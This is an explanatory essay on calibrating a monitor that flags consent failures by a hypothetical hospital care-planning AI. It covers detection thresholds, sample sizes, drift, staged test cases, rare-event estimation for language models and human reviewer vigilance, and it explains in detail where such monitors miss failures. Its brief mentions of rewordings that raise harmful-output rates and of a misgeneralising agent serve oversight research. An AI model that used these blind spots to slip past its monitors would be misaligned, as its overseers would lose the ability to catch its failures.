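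Many detectors instead use probability density, flagging cases that fall where training examples are sparse. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this gives the best possible ranking if unfamiliar cases are spread evenly over the input space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores cases by their distance to nearby training examples, and justifies this by similarly assuming that unfamiliar cases are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region of ordinary ones.

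What counts as "evenly" depends on the units. Suppose the assistant records how many days ago each patient last expressed the opposite wish, and that this number follows an exponential distribution with an average of 100 days among ordinary patients. Measured in days, the density is highest at zero, so a patient who expressed the opposite wish an hour ago looks 2.7 times as typical as one who did so 100 days ago. If an engineer records the logarithm of the number of days instead, the same patient looks nearly 900 times less typical than the other.

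Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this problem is general. Even with a perfect model of the data, a reversible change in how cases are described can give them all the same density or reverse their ranking. They also point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of ordinary cases, and that the data alone don't determine which one to call normal. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because changing the units multiplies both of its densities by the same factor. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) treats choosing a representation of the data as largely equivalent to choosing a distribution for the anomalies. Choosing that distribution openly is better, because a hospital can then ask doctors whether it resembles the breakdowns they fear.

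The distribution also has to be one of breakdowns rather than of unfamiliar cases. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't depend on whether the system makes mistakes on them. They compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on two tasks: recognizing unfamiliar images, and finding images where the model did worse than the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with about 50 human labels each, the correlation between the two rankings of the methods was only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, and 0.04 when they didn't. The correlations were higher on a set of faces labelled by apparent age, at 0.64 and 0.47. A hospital that picked its detector for how well it recognized unfamiliar patients could therefore be optimizing the wrong likelihood ratio, and capping the miss rate for unfamiliar patients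 would not cap it for breakdowns.

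## How much data a promised miss rate needs

With d' = 3, we know that a threshold of 0.674 misses exactly 1% of breakdowns only because the example fixed the breakdown curve in advance. A real hospital would have to set its threshold using the breakdowns it has found. If it has found 100 and puts the threshold just below the second-lowest score, the detector misses 1 of those 100. But future breakdowns will have different scores, and a threshold chosen this way has a true miss rate above 1% about 74% of the time.

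Lowering the threshold until the detector catches all 100 breakdowns still doesn't guarantee a miss rate of 1% or less. If none of the 100 comes from the lowest-scoring 1% of all possible breakdowns, the threshold will be above that whole group's scores and the detector will miss more than 1% of breakdowns. The chance of this is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same problem in a simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases from two bell curves two standard deviations apart. In each data set they chose the threshold that just kept the sample rate of the more serious error at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the error over five parts of the data, did no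 better.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues propose a method that leaves a safety margin. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The user chooses a cap on the miss rate and a small number δ, the acceptable chance that the threshold will break the cap. With breakdowns as the protected class, the steps are:

1. Divide the known breakdowns at random into two halves.
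2. Train the score on one half, together with ordinary cases.
3. Score the other half, which played no part in training, and sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k, calculate the chance that a threshold just below the k-th lowest score breaks the cap.
5. Use the highest rank for which this chance is at most δ, since a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms.

(In the original paper the protected class has low scores, so the ranks run the other way.)

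The calculation in step 4 needs only the binomial distribution. With a cap of 1%, a threshold just below the k-th lowest score breaks the cap when fewer than k of the held-out breakdowns come from the lowest-scoring 1%. Each one comes from that group with probability 1%, so the chance of breaking the cap is

sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) × cap^j × (1 − cap)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n.

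This formula does not depend on the shape of the breakdown curve or the quality of the score. A poor score leads to a low threshold and many false flags, but the promised miss rate still holds. In the simulation, the algorithm kept the true error below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets. In further experiments, repeating the random split several times and taking a majority vote preserved this control and reduced the other type of error.

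The promised miss rate holds even if some breakdowns look exactly like ordinary cases, provided that the held-out sample contains a representative share of them. Suppose 5% of breakdowns look ordinary and the hospital holds out 299 breakdowns. About 15 of them will have ordinary scores, and the lowest of those scores will typically be around −1.7. The algorithm will set the threshold there, so the detector will flag about 95% of all decisions.

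### The smallest sample that supports a promise

The most cautious threshold the algorithm can choose lies just below the lowest held-out score. It breaks the cap with probability (1 − cap)^n. If even this exceeds δ, no other rank will do, so the hospital needs

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − cap)

| Cap on the miss rate | Breakdowns needed for 95% confidence | Breakdowns needed for 99% confidence | Years to collect the 95% sample at 10 a year |
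|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 3 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 300 |

(Tong and colleagues also give 59 for the 5% cap. They give 45 for a 10% cap at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% cap at 90% confidence, but their formula gives those two figures the other way round.)

These figures count only held-out breakdowns. If the hospital uses an equal number to train the score, the wait for a 1% cap doubles to 60 years. Training the score on ordinary cases alone would avoid the extra wait, because the size of the training sample affects false alarms but not the promised miss rate.

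The minimum sample also gives a very cautious threshold. With d' = 3 and a 1% cap at 95% confidence, typical results would be:

| Held-out breakdowns | How many the threshold may miss | False flags a year | Years to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 433,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 345,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 272,000 | 1,000 |
| Curve known exactly | – | 250,000 | – |

So after 30 years of collecting data on breakdowns, the hospital would still raise about 180,000 more false flags a year than if it knew the curve.

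Political scientists have a similar shortage of cases. Tong and colleagues applied their method to 50 years of records on state-led mass killings, which contained 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. With half of the onsets held out, the method could not have guaranteed a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence at any threshold. They suggested accepting a miss rate of up to about 20% to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 40%. Onsets in these records were nearly 1,000 times as common as breakdowns in the care-planning assistant's decisions.

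A hospital that can't wait for more data could assume a shape for the breakdown curve. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) did this in *Neyman-Pearson classification* after noticing that a standard lung cancer data set has only 31 cases of the rarer type, while a 5% cap on the miss rate requires 59. They assume that both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. They then set the threshold using estimates of the averages and the spread, so the method has no minimum sample size.

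Under this kind of assumption, three years of breakdowns would be enough for the care-planning assistant. If breakdown scores follow a bell curve whose average and spread the hospital must estimate, 30 breakdowns support a 1% cap on the miss rate at 95% confidence, with roughly 510,000 false flags a year. But this result depends on the shape of the curve's far lower tail, and 30 breakdowns provide almost no evidence about that. If 5% of breakdowns are hidden, a sample of 30 will contain none of them about 21% of the time. The scores would then look like a bell curve, and the hospital would set the threshold near 0 and miss about 2.6% of breakdowns.

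The umbrella algorithm assumes that the held-out breakdowns are independent and come from the same population as future ones. Thirty years of records would fit this assumption poorly. Several breakdowns involving one patient are not independent, and medicine changes over that time. The hospital would also replace the assistant many times, and a new version may have learned a different concept of consent that breaks down in different places. Rescoring the old records would not fix this, because some old breakdowns would no longer be breakdowns and new ones would be missing.

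The way the hospital finds breakdowns can also bias the sample. If reviewers see only decisions that the current detector flags, every breakdown they find will have a score above the current threshold. The algorithm would then set the new threshold at or above the old one, however many breakdowns the detector was missing. The hospital could avoid this bias by reviewing every decision, but collecting 299 breakdowns would then take about 30 million reviews. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take 83 full-time reviewers 30 years.

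### Calibrating on ordinary cases

Ordinary decisions are much easier to collect because nearly all of the assistant's decisions are ordinary, whether or not anyone has checked them. The same formula requires 299 ordinary scores to cap the false-alarm rate at 1% with 95% confidence. The assistant makes that many decisions in under three hours.

When designers have no examples of what they want to detect, they usually calibrate the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary data. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) describe a detector for unfamiliar images and prove that ordinary images are enough to control its false-alarm rate. They add that trading false alarms off against misses would require unfamiliar images too. A poor underlying model makes the detector miss more unfamiliar images but doesn't change its false-alarm rate.

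With false alarms capped at 1%, the care-planning detector could miss between 25% of breakdowns (if d' is 3) and 91% (if d' is 1). The ordinary scores would be the same either way, so the hospital could not learn its miss rate from ordinary data, however much it collected.

The false-alarm rate can also slip after calibration. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors in 96 settings that combined image, text and document models with various data sets. A detector calibrated once on training data, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, had an actual rate of 19.4%, or 1.94 times the target. Across the families of models, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.2. A detector calibrated on fresh ordinary data had a rate of 10.0%, so the excess came from a difference between the training data and later ordinary data. (The paper is a single-author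 preprint whose code was not yet public.)

The drift was mainly a change in how widely the features varied. Correcting only their averages did not help. Correcting both averages and spread removed about 75% of the excess when the correction used full knowledge of the new data, but only about 38% when the detector had to estimate the correction as it went along.

A false-alarm rate that doubles at a 10% target could grow much more at a higher threshold. The care-planning assistant's ordinary scores might keep the same average but spread out enough to turn a 10% false-alarm rate into 19.4%. At a threshold of 3, false flags would then rise 16-fold, from 1,350 to about 22,000 a year.

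The hospital would at least notice this, because the reviewers would be overwhelmed. It might not notice if the breakdown scores drifted, because the miss rate would rise while the number of flags barely changed.

Letting the detector update itself from new cases to correct for drift is risky when breakdowns are rare. Balachandran tested detectors that add the most anomalous-looking cases to a collection of anomalies, then compare later cases with that collection. When anomalies were scarce and arrived in bursts, ordinary cases soon made up more than 90% of the collection. The detectors then gave high scores to similar ordinary cases and added those too. When anomalies made up at most 10% of cases, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.163 on average. At 1%, the lowest rate tested and 1,000 times the assistant's base rate, the area fell in all 96 settings.

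Balachandran also gives a correction that adjusts the threshold using recent, unlabelled cases, without changing the collection. Across 1,695 tests with substantial drift, the false-alarm rate never exceeded its target and averaged 4.2%. With the correction, though, the detector caught a median of only 67% as many anomalies as it would have with the ideal threshold.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a change in ordinary cases can produce the same rise in high scores as the arrival of anomalies that resemble unusual ordinary cases. Balachandran proves that when anomalies make up 5% of the stream, any method that keeps false alarms at 10% without labels can catch at most 69% of them in the worst case. At the assistant's base rate, the same formula gives a ceiling above 99.9%, so this limit hardly matters for rare breakdowns. However, the hospital can explain a sudden increase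 in flags only by reviewing some of them.

### Staged breakdowns

If real breakdowns are too rare, the hospital could ask doctors to invent some or have a language model write thousands. Within weeks, it could hold out 2,995 of these staged cases, enough to meet a 0.1% cap on the miss rate at 95% confidence. But the cap would be guaranteed only if real breakdowns had the same features, in the same proportions, as the staged ones.

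Suppose every staged case resembles the man with the brain implant, with d' = 3, and that the hospital has enough of them to find the exact 1% threshold of 0.674. If 20% of real breakdowns are of another kind, with a d' of only 1, the detector misses 37% of that kind and 8.2% of breakdowns overall. In the worst case, where the detector misses every breakdown that the staged cases fail to represent, the overall miss rate is

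(1 − s) × cap + s

where s is the share of unrepresented breakdowns. With a 1% cap, s has to be below about 1% to keep the overall miss rate under 2%.

To check s, the hospital would again need real breakdowns. If all 10 from the past year resemble the staged ones, s could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that s is below 1% would take 299 real breakdowns, all resembling the staged ones, and the staged cases were supposed to make collecting that many unnecessary.

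*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a language-model safety detector fitted to a fixed set of harms may generalize poorly to new ones, so its two detectors learned only from safe inputs. They reached areas under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.94 across six models. A simple classifier trained with unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the same tests. Unsafe examples therefore improved detection a great deal when the test contained the same kinds of harm.

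Staged cases are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the detector misses 30 of 100 plausible staged breakdowns, the hospital has good reason to distrust it, but even a detector that catches all 100 may still miss kinds of breakdown that nobody imagined.

### Bounding the base rate after finding nothing

Many hospitals would not know the base rate either. Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen decisions and find no breakdowns. If the true base rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding nothing is a 95% upper bound on the base rate. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this bound is approximately

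3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is another form of the sample-size formula, applied to breakdowns among decisions instead of misses among breakdowns.

One reviewer could check 10,000 decisions in about ten months. If she found no breakdowns, the base rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 breakdowns a year, which is 30 times the true figure of 10 in the running case. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 unnecessary reviews, the cost rule puts the threshold at 1.5 for 10 breakdowns a year but at 0.37 for 300. A hospital that used the lower threshold would raise 357,000 false flags a year instead of 66,800.

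Reviewing more decisions reduces the uncertainty slowly. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 reviews with no breakdowns, and if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would probably find at least one and the bound would be higher. Even if they checked a whole year's decisions and found all 10 breakdowns, a 90% confidence interval for the yearly average would run from 5.4 to 17.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every breakdown they see. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Two years without a reported breakdown don't count as 2,000,000 checked decisions if nobody reviewed those decisions.

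### Estimating events too rare for the sample

AI developers have a related problem with language models. A model may do something harmful once in millions of answers, but a test covers only a few thousand. Several methods estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event. If one of them worked for breakdowns, it could narrow the range of plausible base rates or miss rates long before 30 years had passed.

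Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often very small models, with one to four layers, produce a particular token when their input comes from a precisely defined random source. They used about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary random sampling would usually have found nothing.

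The best methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different source that makes the rare event more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new source as under the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers did less well but still beat random sampling. The simplest of these fitted a bell curve and extended it into the tail, and was barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

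In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They first showed why a single answer per request is a poor test. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

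To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, they altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it and weighted them by how likely the original model was to give each one. This matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

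However, small changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised that chance to 19%. An accurate estimate for one situation may therefore be of little use in predicting the probability in another.

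In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed this variation between requests. They measured the probability p of a harmful output for each of 100 to 1,000 test requests, and used the highest values to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The method converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Extending a line fitted to the ten highest scores gives an estimate of p for requests too rare to appear in the test.

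Across tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, instead of only the most dangerous, underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

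Estimating the base rate to within a factor of ten would be accurate enough to help the hospital, since a tenfold error moves the cost-based threshold by only 0.77. But these methods would have to meet several conditions before they could estimate breakdowns.

Estimating a miss rate requires someone or something that can recognize the event. Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a model could reliably recognize breakdowns of consent, the hospital could use it as the detector. Human reviewers could judge the cases instead, but only a few thousand of them.

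The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also need a score for how close each ordinary decision came to a breakdown. The obvious candidate is how often the assistant changes its verdict when given the same case repeatedly. That might work for breakdowns that make the assistant waver, but it would fail if the assistant gave the same wrong verdict every time, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right.

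The rarest cases must also be more extreme versions of the common ones, or a line fitted to the common ones will give wrong estimates for the rarest. A man whose implant changes his wishes, for example, is not an extreme version of a patient who hesitates over a new tablet. The test cases must come from the same population as future ones. Jones and colleagues assume this and leave changes in the population for later work, but a new treatment could cause a kind of breakdown that no earlier patient could have had.

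Importance sampling also requires weights, which are hard to calculate for patients. A language model gives an exact probability for every answer, so its answers are easy to weight. To weight an invented patient, the hospital would need to know how often such a patient turns up among its million decisions. If it got this wrong by a factor of 100, its estimate of the base rate could be wrong by the same factor. The invented patients would also have to include every kind of breakdown, because any kind left out would add nothing to the estimate, and the hospital could not tell from the result that it was missing.

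Importance sampling is much better suited to a narrower question. Once the hospital knows about the man with the implant, it could use the method to estimate how often the assistant would act on his "yes" if the same case came up thousands of times.

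## What happens after a flag

So far, we have assumed that every flag leads to a ten-minute review that corrects the breakdown. A hospital can respond in other ways, and the best threshold depends on the response, because the response affects both the cost of an unnecessary response and the cost of a miss in the cost rule.

### Cheaper responses justify lower thresholds

Suppose the care-planning assistant can respond to a high score in five ways. It can hold the decision for an hour, or fall back on a cautious default, such as leaving the patient's current care unchanged until tomorrow. It can pass the case to a second automated system, which asks the patient a few more questions, or to a human reviewer. Or it can stop work altogether until staff have investigated.

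The losses below are invented and measured in human reviews. For now, we assume that d' = 3 and that each response prevents harm worth 100,000 reviews if the decision is a breakdown.

| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Best threshold | Unnecessary responses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour delay | 0.01 | −0.04 | 514,000 |
| Cautious default | 0.05 | 0.50 | 308,000 |
| Second automated check | 0.1 | 0.73 | 232,000 |
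| Human review | 1 | 1.5 | 66,800 |
| Full stop | 1,000 | 3.8 | 72 |

Making a response 100 times cheaper lowers its best threshold by about 1.5. A full stop costs so much that it is worthwhile only at a threshold of 3.8, where the detector catches about 2 of the year's 10 breakdowns.

But milder responses often prevent less harm. The hour's delay might prevent only 1% of the harm that a review would if nobody uses the hour to look into the case. Its best threshold would then be 1.5, the same as for a review, because the threshold depends on the ratio of the burden of a false alarm to the harm the response prevents.

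A hospital can also combine responses. Suppose a delay prevents 30% of the harm and a review prevents all of it. The assistant would act normally at scores below 0.37 and delay between 0.37 and 1.62, where delaying is better than doing nothing. Above 1.62, it would ask for a review, because preventing the remaining 70% of the harm justifies the extra cost.

False alarms are just as much of a problem in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long it is best to wait before acting on an alarm. In the paper's simulations, a simplified waiting rule did better than other policies often used in practice.

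### Two thresholds and a zone of indecision

A hospital that caps error rates instead of weighing the consequences of each kind of error may also need two thresholds, because one threshold often can't keep both misses and false alarms below their caps. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) use a classifier that clears cases scoring below a lower threshold, labels those above an upper one as breakdowns, and leaves the rest undecided.

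The caps then apply only to decided cases. With caps of 1%, the classifier may clear at most 1% of the breakdowns it decides and declare a breakdown in at most 1% of the ordinary cases it decides. Rava and Gang prove that the rule with the fewest undecided cases compares the likelihood ratio with two cutoffs, sometimes randomizing when the ratio equals a cutoff.

For the care-planning assistant, with d' = 3 and both caps at 1%, the thresholds are 0.55 and 2.45. About 284,000 decisions a year fall between them and are left undecided. That is more than the 250,000 flags from a single threshold with a 1% miss rate, so the middle zone saves no work if a person has to review every case in it. It helps if the hospital has a response to those cases that takes less work than human review.

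The detector classifies about 7,100 ordinary decisions as breakdowns, along with 7 real ones. Only about 1 in 1,000 of these definite verdicts is correct. The detector still meets both caps because they don't control precision. A full stop would be a poor automatic response to such a verdict.

In practice the hospital would have to find the two thresholds from data. Rava and Gang give a method that keeps both error rates under their caps with a chosen level of confidence, however poor the score is. They tested it on two equally common classes whose scores followed bell curves centered two standard deviations apart, with caps of 10%. The best possible rule left 19% of cases undecided, while their method, calibrated on 500 cases from each class, left 42%. With the curves three standard deviations apart, the figures were 0% and 1.7%.

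The method did worse on real data. On COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending, it left 64% of people undecided when both caps were 25% and 96% when both were 20%. The care-planning assistant would take 50 years to produce 500 breakdowns for calibration. Rava and Gang leave open how best to divide the data between training and calibration when one class is scarce.

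### A detector followed by a reviewer

With its threshold at 0.674, the detector misses 1% of breakdowns and passes on about 250,000 false flags a year. Suppose the reviewer recognizes 95% of the breakdowns she sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the ordinary cases. If her errors are independent of the detector's, a year looks like this:

| Stage | Real breakdowns remaining | Ordinary decisions remaining |
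|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the detector | 9.9 | 250,000 |
| After the reviewer | 9.4 | 2,500 |

After the reviewer removes 99% of the false alarms, about 1 in 270 confirmed cases is real, compared with 1 in 25,000 flags before review. A single detector would need a d' of about 4.4 to do as well.

However, the detector misses 0.1 breakdowns a year and the reviewer misses another 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The reviewer now causes five of every six misses. A perfect detector would reduce the total only to 0.5, but a reviewer who caught 99% of flagged breakdowns would reduce it to 0.2.

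Mistakes in review can also be harder to recover from than missed flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags errors in payments from SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and staff correct them. In the version that combines AI flagging with ordinary review, unflagged cases can still be reviewed, but flagged cases get no further check. This makes the system slightly more vulnerable to failed corrections than to missed flags. In the simulation, 24 jurisdictions met the error target when reviewers corrected fewer of the flagged errors, and 25 met it when the AI flagged fewer errors. A hospital could guard against the same weakness by giving a sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer.

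The figure of 2,500 false alarms also depends on the detector and the reviewer making independent errors. A patient with a brain implant who does consent may get a high score from the detector and also worry the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer would wrongly confirm 1% of all ordinary decisions, and the detector flags every one of those. She would then confirm 10,000 false alarms a year, as many as if she had read all million decisions.

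Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found this kind of overlap in face recognition, where an algorithm declares a match if two photographs score above a threshold and a person then checks the result. They selected the highest-scoring pairs of different people that four commercial algorithms would wrongly match at each of three levels of strictness, so the results approximate a lower limit on human performance. Then 801 untrained volunteers each rated 12 pairs, nine of them false matches, without seeing the algorithm's decision. Their performance varied by algorithm, and although they could catch false matches, they did worse on those that would pass a stricter threshold. If the same is true of consent, a reviewer's error rate on borderline flags would underestimate their error rate on flags with very high scores.

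Shared misses are less of a problem here because a breakdown gets through if either the detector or the reviewer misses it. If both missed the same breakdowns, the total miss rate would fall from 6% to 5%.

Shared misses matter when either stage can raise the alarm alone. Two detectors with thresholds of 0.674 and independent errors would together miss 0.01% of breakdowns and flag 44% of ordinary decisions. But if 5% of breakdowns scored like ordinary decisions on both detectors, the pair would miss about 2.8% of all breakdowns.

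### Reviewers who almost never see a breakdown

A 95% hit rate is optimistic for this job because each of the 21 reviewers reads about 12,000 flags a year and sees a real breakdown about once every two years.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that no tool was there. A reviewer who missed 30% of flagged breakdowns would miss about 3 a year, compared with 0.1 a year for the detector.

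Some of these errors may be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always answer "absent" can get into the habit of pressing that button too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer can help in such cases, but trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 40–60% of trials contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them from other things, but they required much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in required evidence was 1.8 standard deviations, measured across people and not on the detector's scale. The funnel plot suggested that small studies with large effects were over-represented,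 so the true shift may be smaller.

The reviewer also has a threshold, which rises when breakdowns are rare. That would be sensible if misses and false alarms were equally bad. But in a hospital that considers a miss 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the reviewer's higher threshold partly defeats the purpose of the detector's low one.

In most of Caruso and colleagues' comparisons, targets appeared in 2–5% of trials, while a breakdown turns up in 0.004% of flags. The closest evidence comes from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.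 However, players searched for 78 kinds of item at once, so a rare item competed for their attention with many that were more common. Reading a care record also differs from searching a picture, so the exact rates may not carry over.

False warnings also slow people down. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) reports a preliminary laboratory experiment in which participants did a tracking task and responded to warnings, with bonuses for accurate tracking and quick responses. They responded quickly when most warnings were real and mostly slowly when few were. When the share of real warnings was moderate to low, their responses split into fast and slow groups.

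Their strategies were close to the best possible for the bonuses on offer. If a hospital pays or promotes reviewers for clearing their queue, reviewers who understand those incentives may therefore dismiss flags quickly.

Some evidence supports accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on a second task, and concludes that systems prone to misses harm performance. But at a threshold of 0.674, the care-planning detector produces about 2.5 million false alarms for every miss. Its real alarms are also far rarer than those in the intrusion-detection systems that *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes, even though more than 95% of those systems' alarms are often false.

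### When a lower threshold misses more breakdowns

The overall hit rate is the detector's hit rate multiplied by the reviewer's. Lowering the threshold therefore increases total misses if the reviewer's hit rate falls by a larger proportion than the detector's rises.

At low thresholds, a very small fall in the reviewer's hit rate can cancel the benefit of lowering the threshold further. Lowering it from 0.674 to −0.09 raises the detector's hit rate from 99% to 99.9% and more than doubles the number of flags. If the extra flags reduce the reviewer's hit rate from 95% to below 94.1%, the hospital will miss more breakdowns than before.

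The search experiments used far more common targets, so they don't show whether halving an already tiny precision would lower a reviewer's detection rate by one percentage point. But there is reason to expect some fall, even if she is perfectly rational. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long someone should spend checking work that may contain an error. If an error is there, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of not having found it yet decays exponentially. Another minute is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the value of a minute of the checker's time.

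For an error that costs c minutes, with a negligible cost of repair, the checker should stop when the chance that the work contains an error she hasn't found reaches κ/c. If q is the chance of an error at the start, she should check for

κ × ln(q × c / κ) minutes

and not check at all if q is below κ/c.

Suppose finding a breakdown takes 5 minutes on average and a miss is as bad as spending 1,000,000 minutes on review, or 100,000 ten-minute reviews. The reviewer should stop when the chance of an undiscovered breakdown falls to 1 in 200,000. Over 250,000 flags a year, this small risk per flag adds up to an average of 1.25 missed breakdowns.

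| Threshold | Minutes per flag | Missed by the detector a year | Missed by the reviewer a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.27 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.674 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| −0.09 | 7 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Total misses are lowest at a threshold of about 1.27. Below that, the reviewer spends less time on each flag because it is less likely to be real, and the breakdowns she overlooks outnumber the extra ones the detector catches.

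This result assumes that she knows only that the detector raised a flag. If she could also see the score, she could spend longer on high scores and skip those below 1.27, and lowering the threshold further would neither help nor hurt. Showing reviewers the score is an easy improvement, as long as the scores are reliable. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues found that people who set an alarm's threshold themselves in a simulated quality-control task came closest to the best setting when they knew the alarm's precision, though their settings were still not optimal.

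Replacing the human reviewer with an AI system may not remove the problem. Lijo had one AI model check another's drafts of business briefs, each with nine figures that the checker could compare with company filings. When he told the checker that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Its effort switched between all and nothing, whereas the theoretical model predicts a gradual rise. The experiment tested only one model as the checker, and Lijo cautions that the results are not direct evidence about people.

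Training reviewers to be more vigilant has proved difficult. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only change that increased detection of rare targets was to interrupt normal work with bursts of frequent targets and tell people during the bursts whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. Feedback after every trial seems to be a bad idea in normal work, since Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in studies that gave it.

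The hospital could instead mix staged breakdowns into the queue. Adding 2,500 a year would give reviewers 1% more work and raise the share of flags that contain a breakdown, real or staged, to about 1%. It would also let the hospital measure its reviewers' hit rate, for which 10 real breakdowns a year are too few. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback reduced misses in a letter-search task, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. Staged cases about brain implants might therefore do little to help reviewers catch breakdowns in patients with dementia. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having two people read each image.

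A second automated check could also reduce the false flags that people have to review. If it dismissed 95% of the false flags and 1% of the real ones, and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 1 in 1,300 of the remaining flags would be real, instead of 1 in 25,000. Reviewers would have 12,500 flags to read instead of 250,000, and the hospital would miss about one extra breakdown every ten years.

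### Pooling evidence over time

Some breakdowns persist, so the detector can add up evidence from several cases. The man with the implant may face a series of decisions while the device is running, and a change to the implant's software could affect many patients at once.

If the detector averages four independent scores from the same breakdown, the standard deviation halves while the distance between the means for breakdowns and ordinary cases stays the same. The separation therefore doubles from 3 to 6 standard deviations. At a 1% miss rate, the false-alarm rate drops from 25% to about 0.012%.

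The detector doesn't usually know when a breakdown began, so it can't know which four scores to average. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, deals with this by keeping a running total:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each case, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. At d' = 3, this is 3 times the score minus 4.5.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise a flag when the total exceeds a fixed limit.

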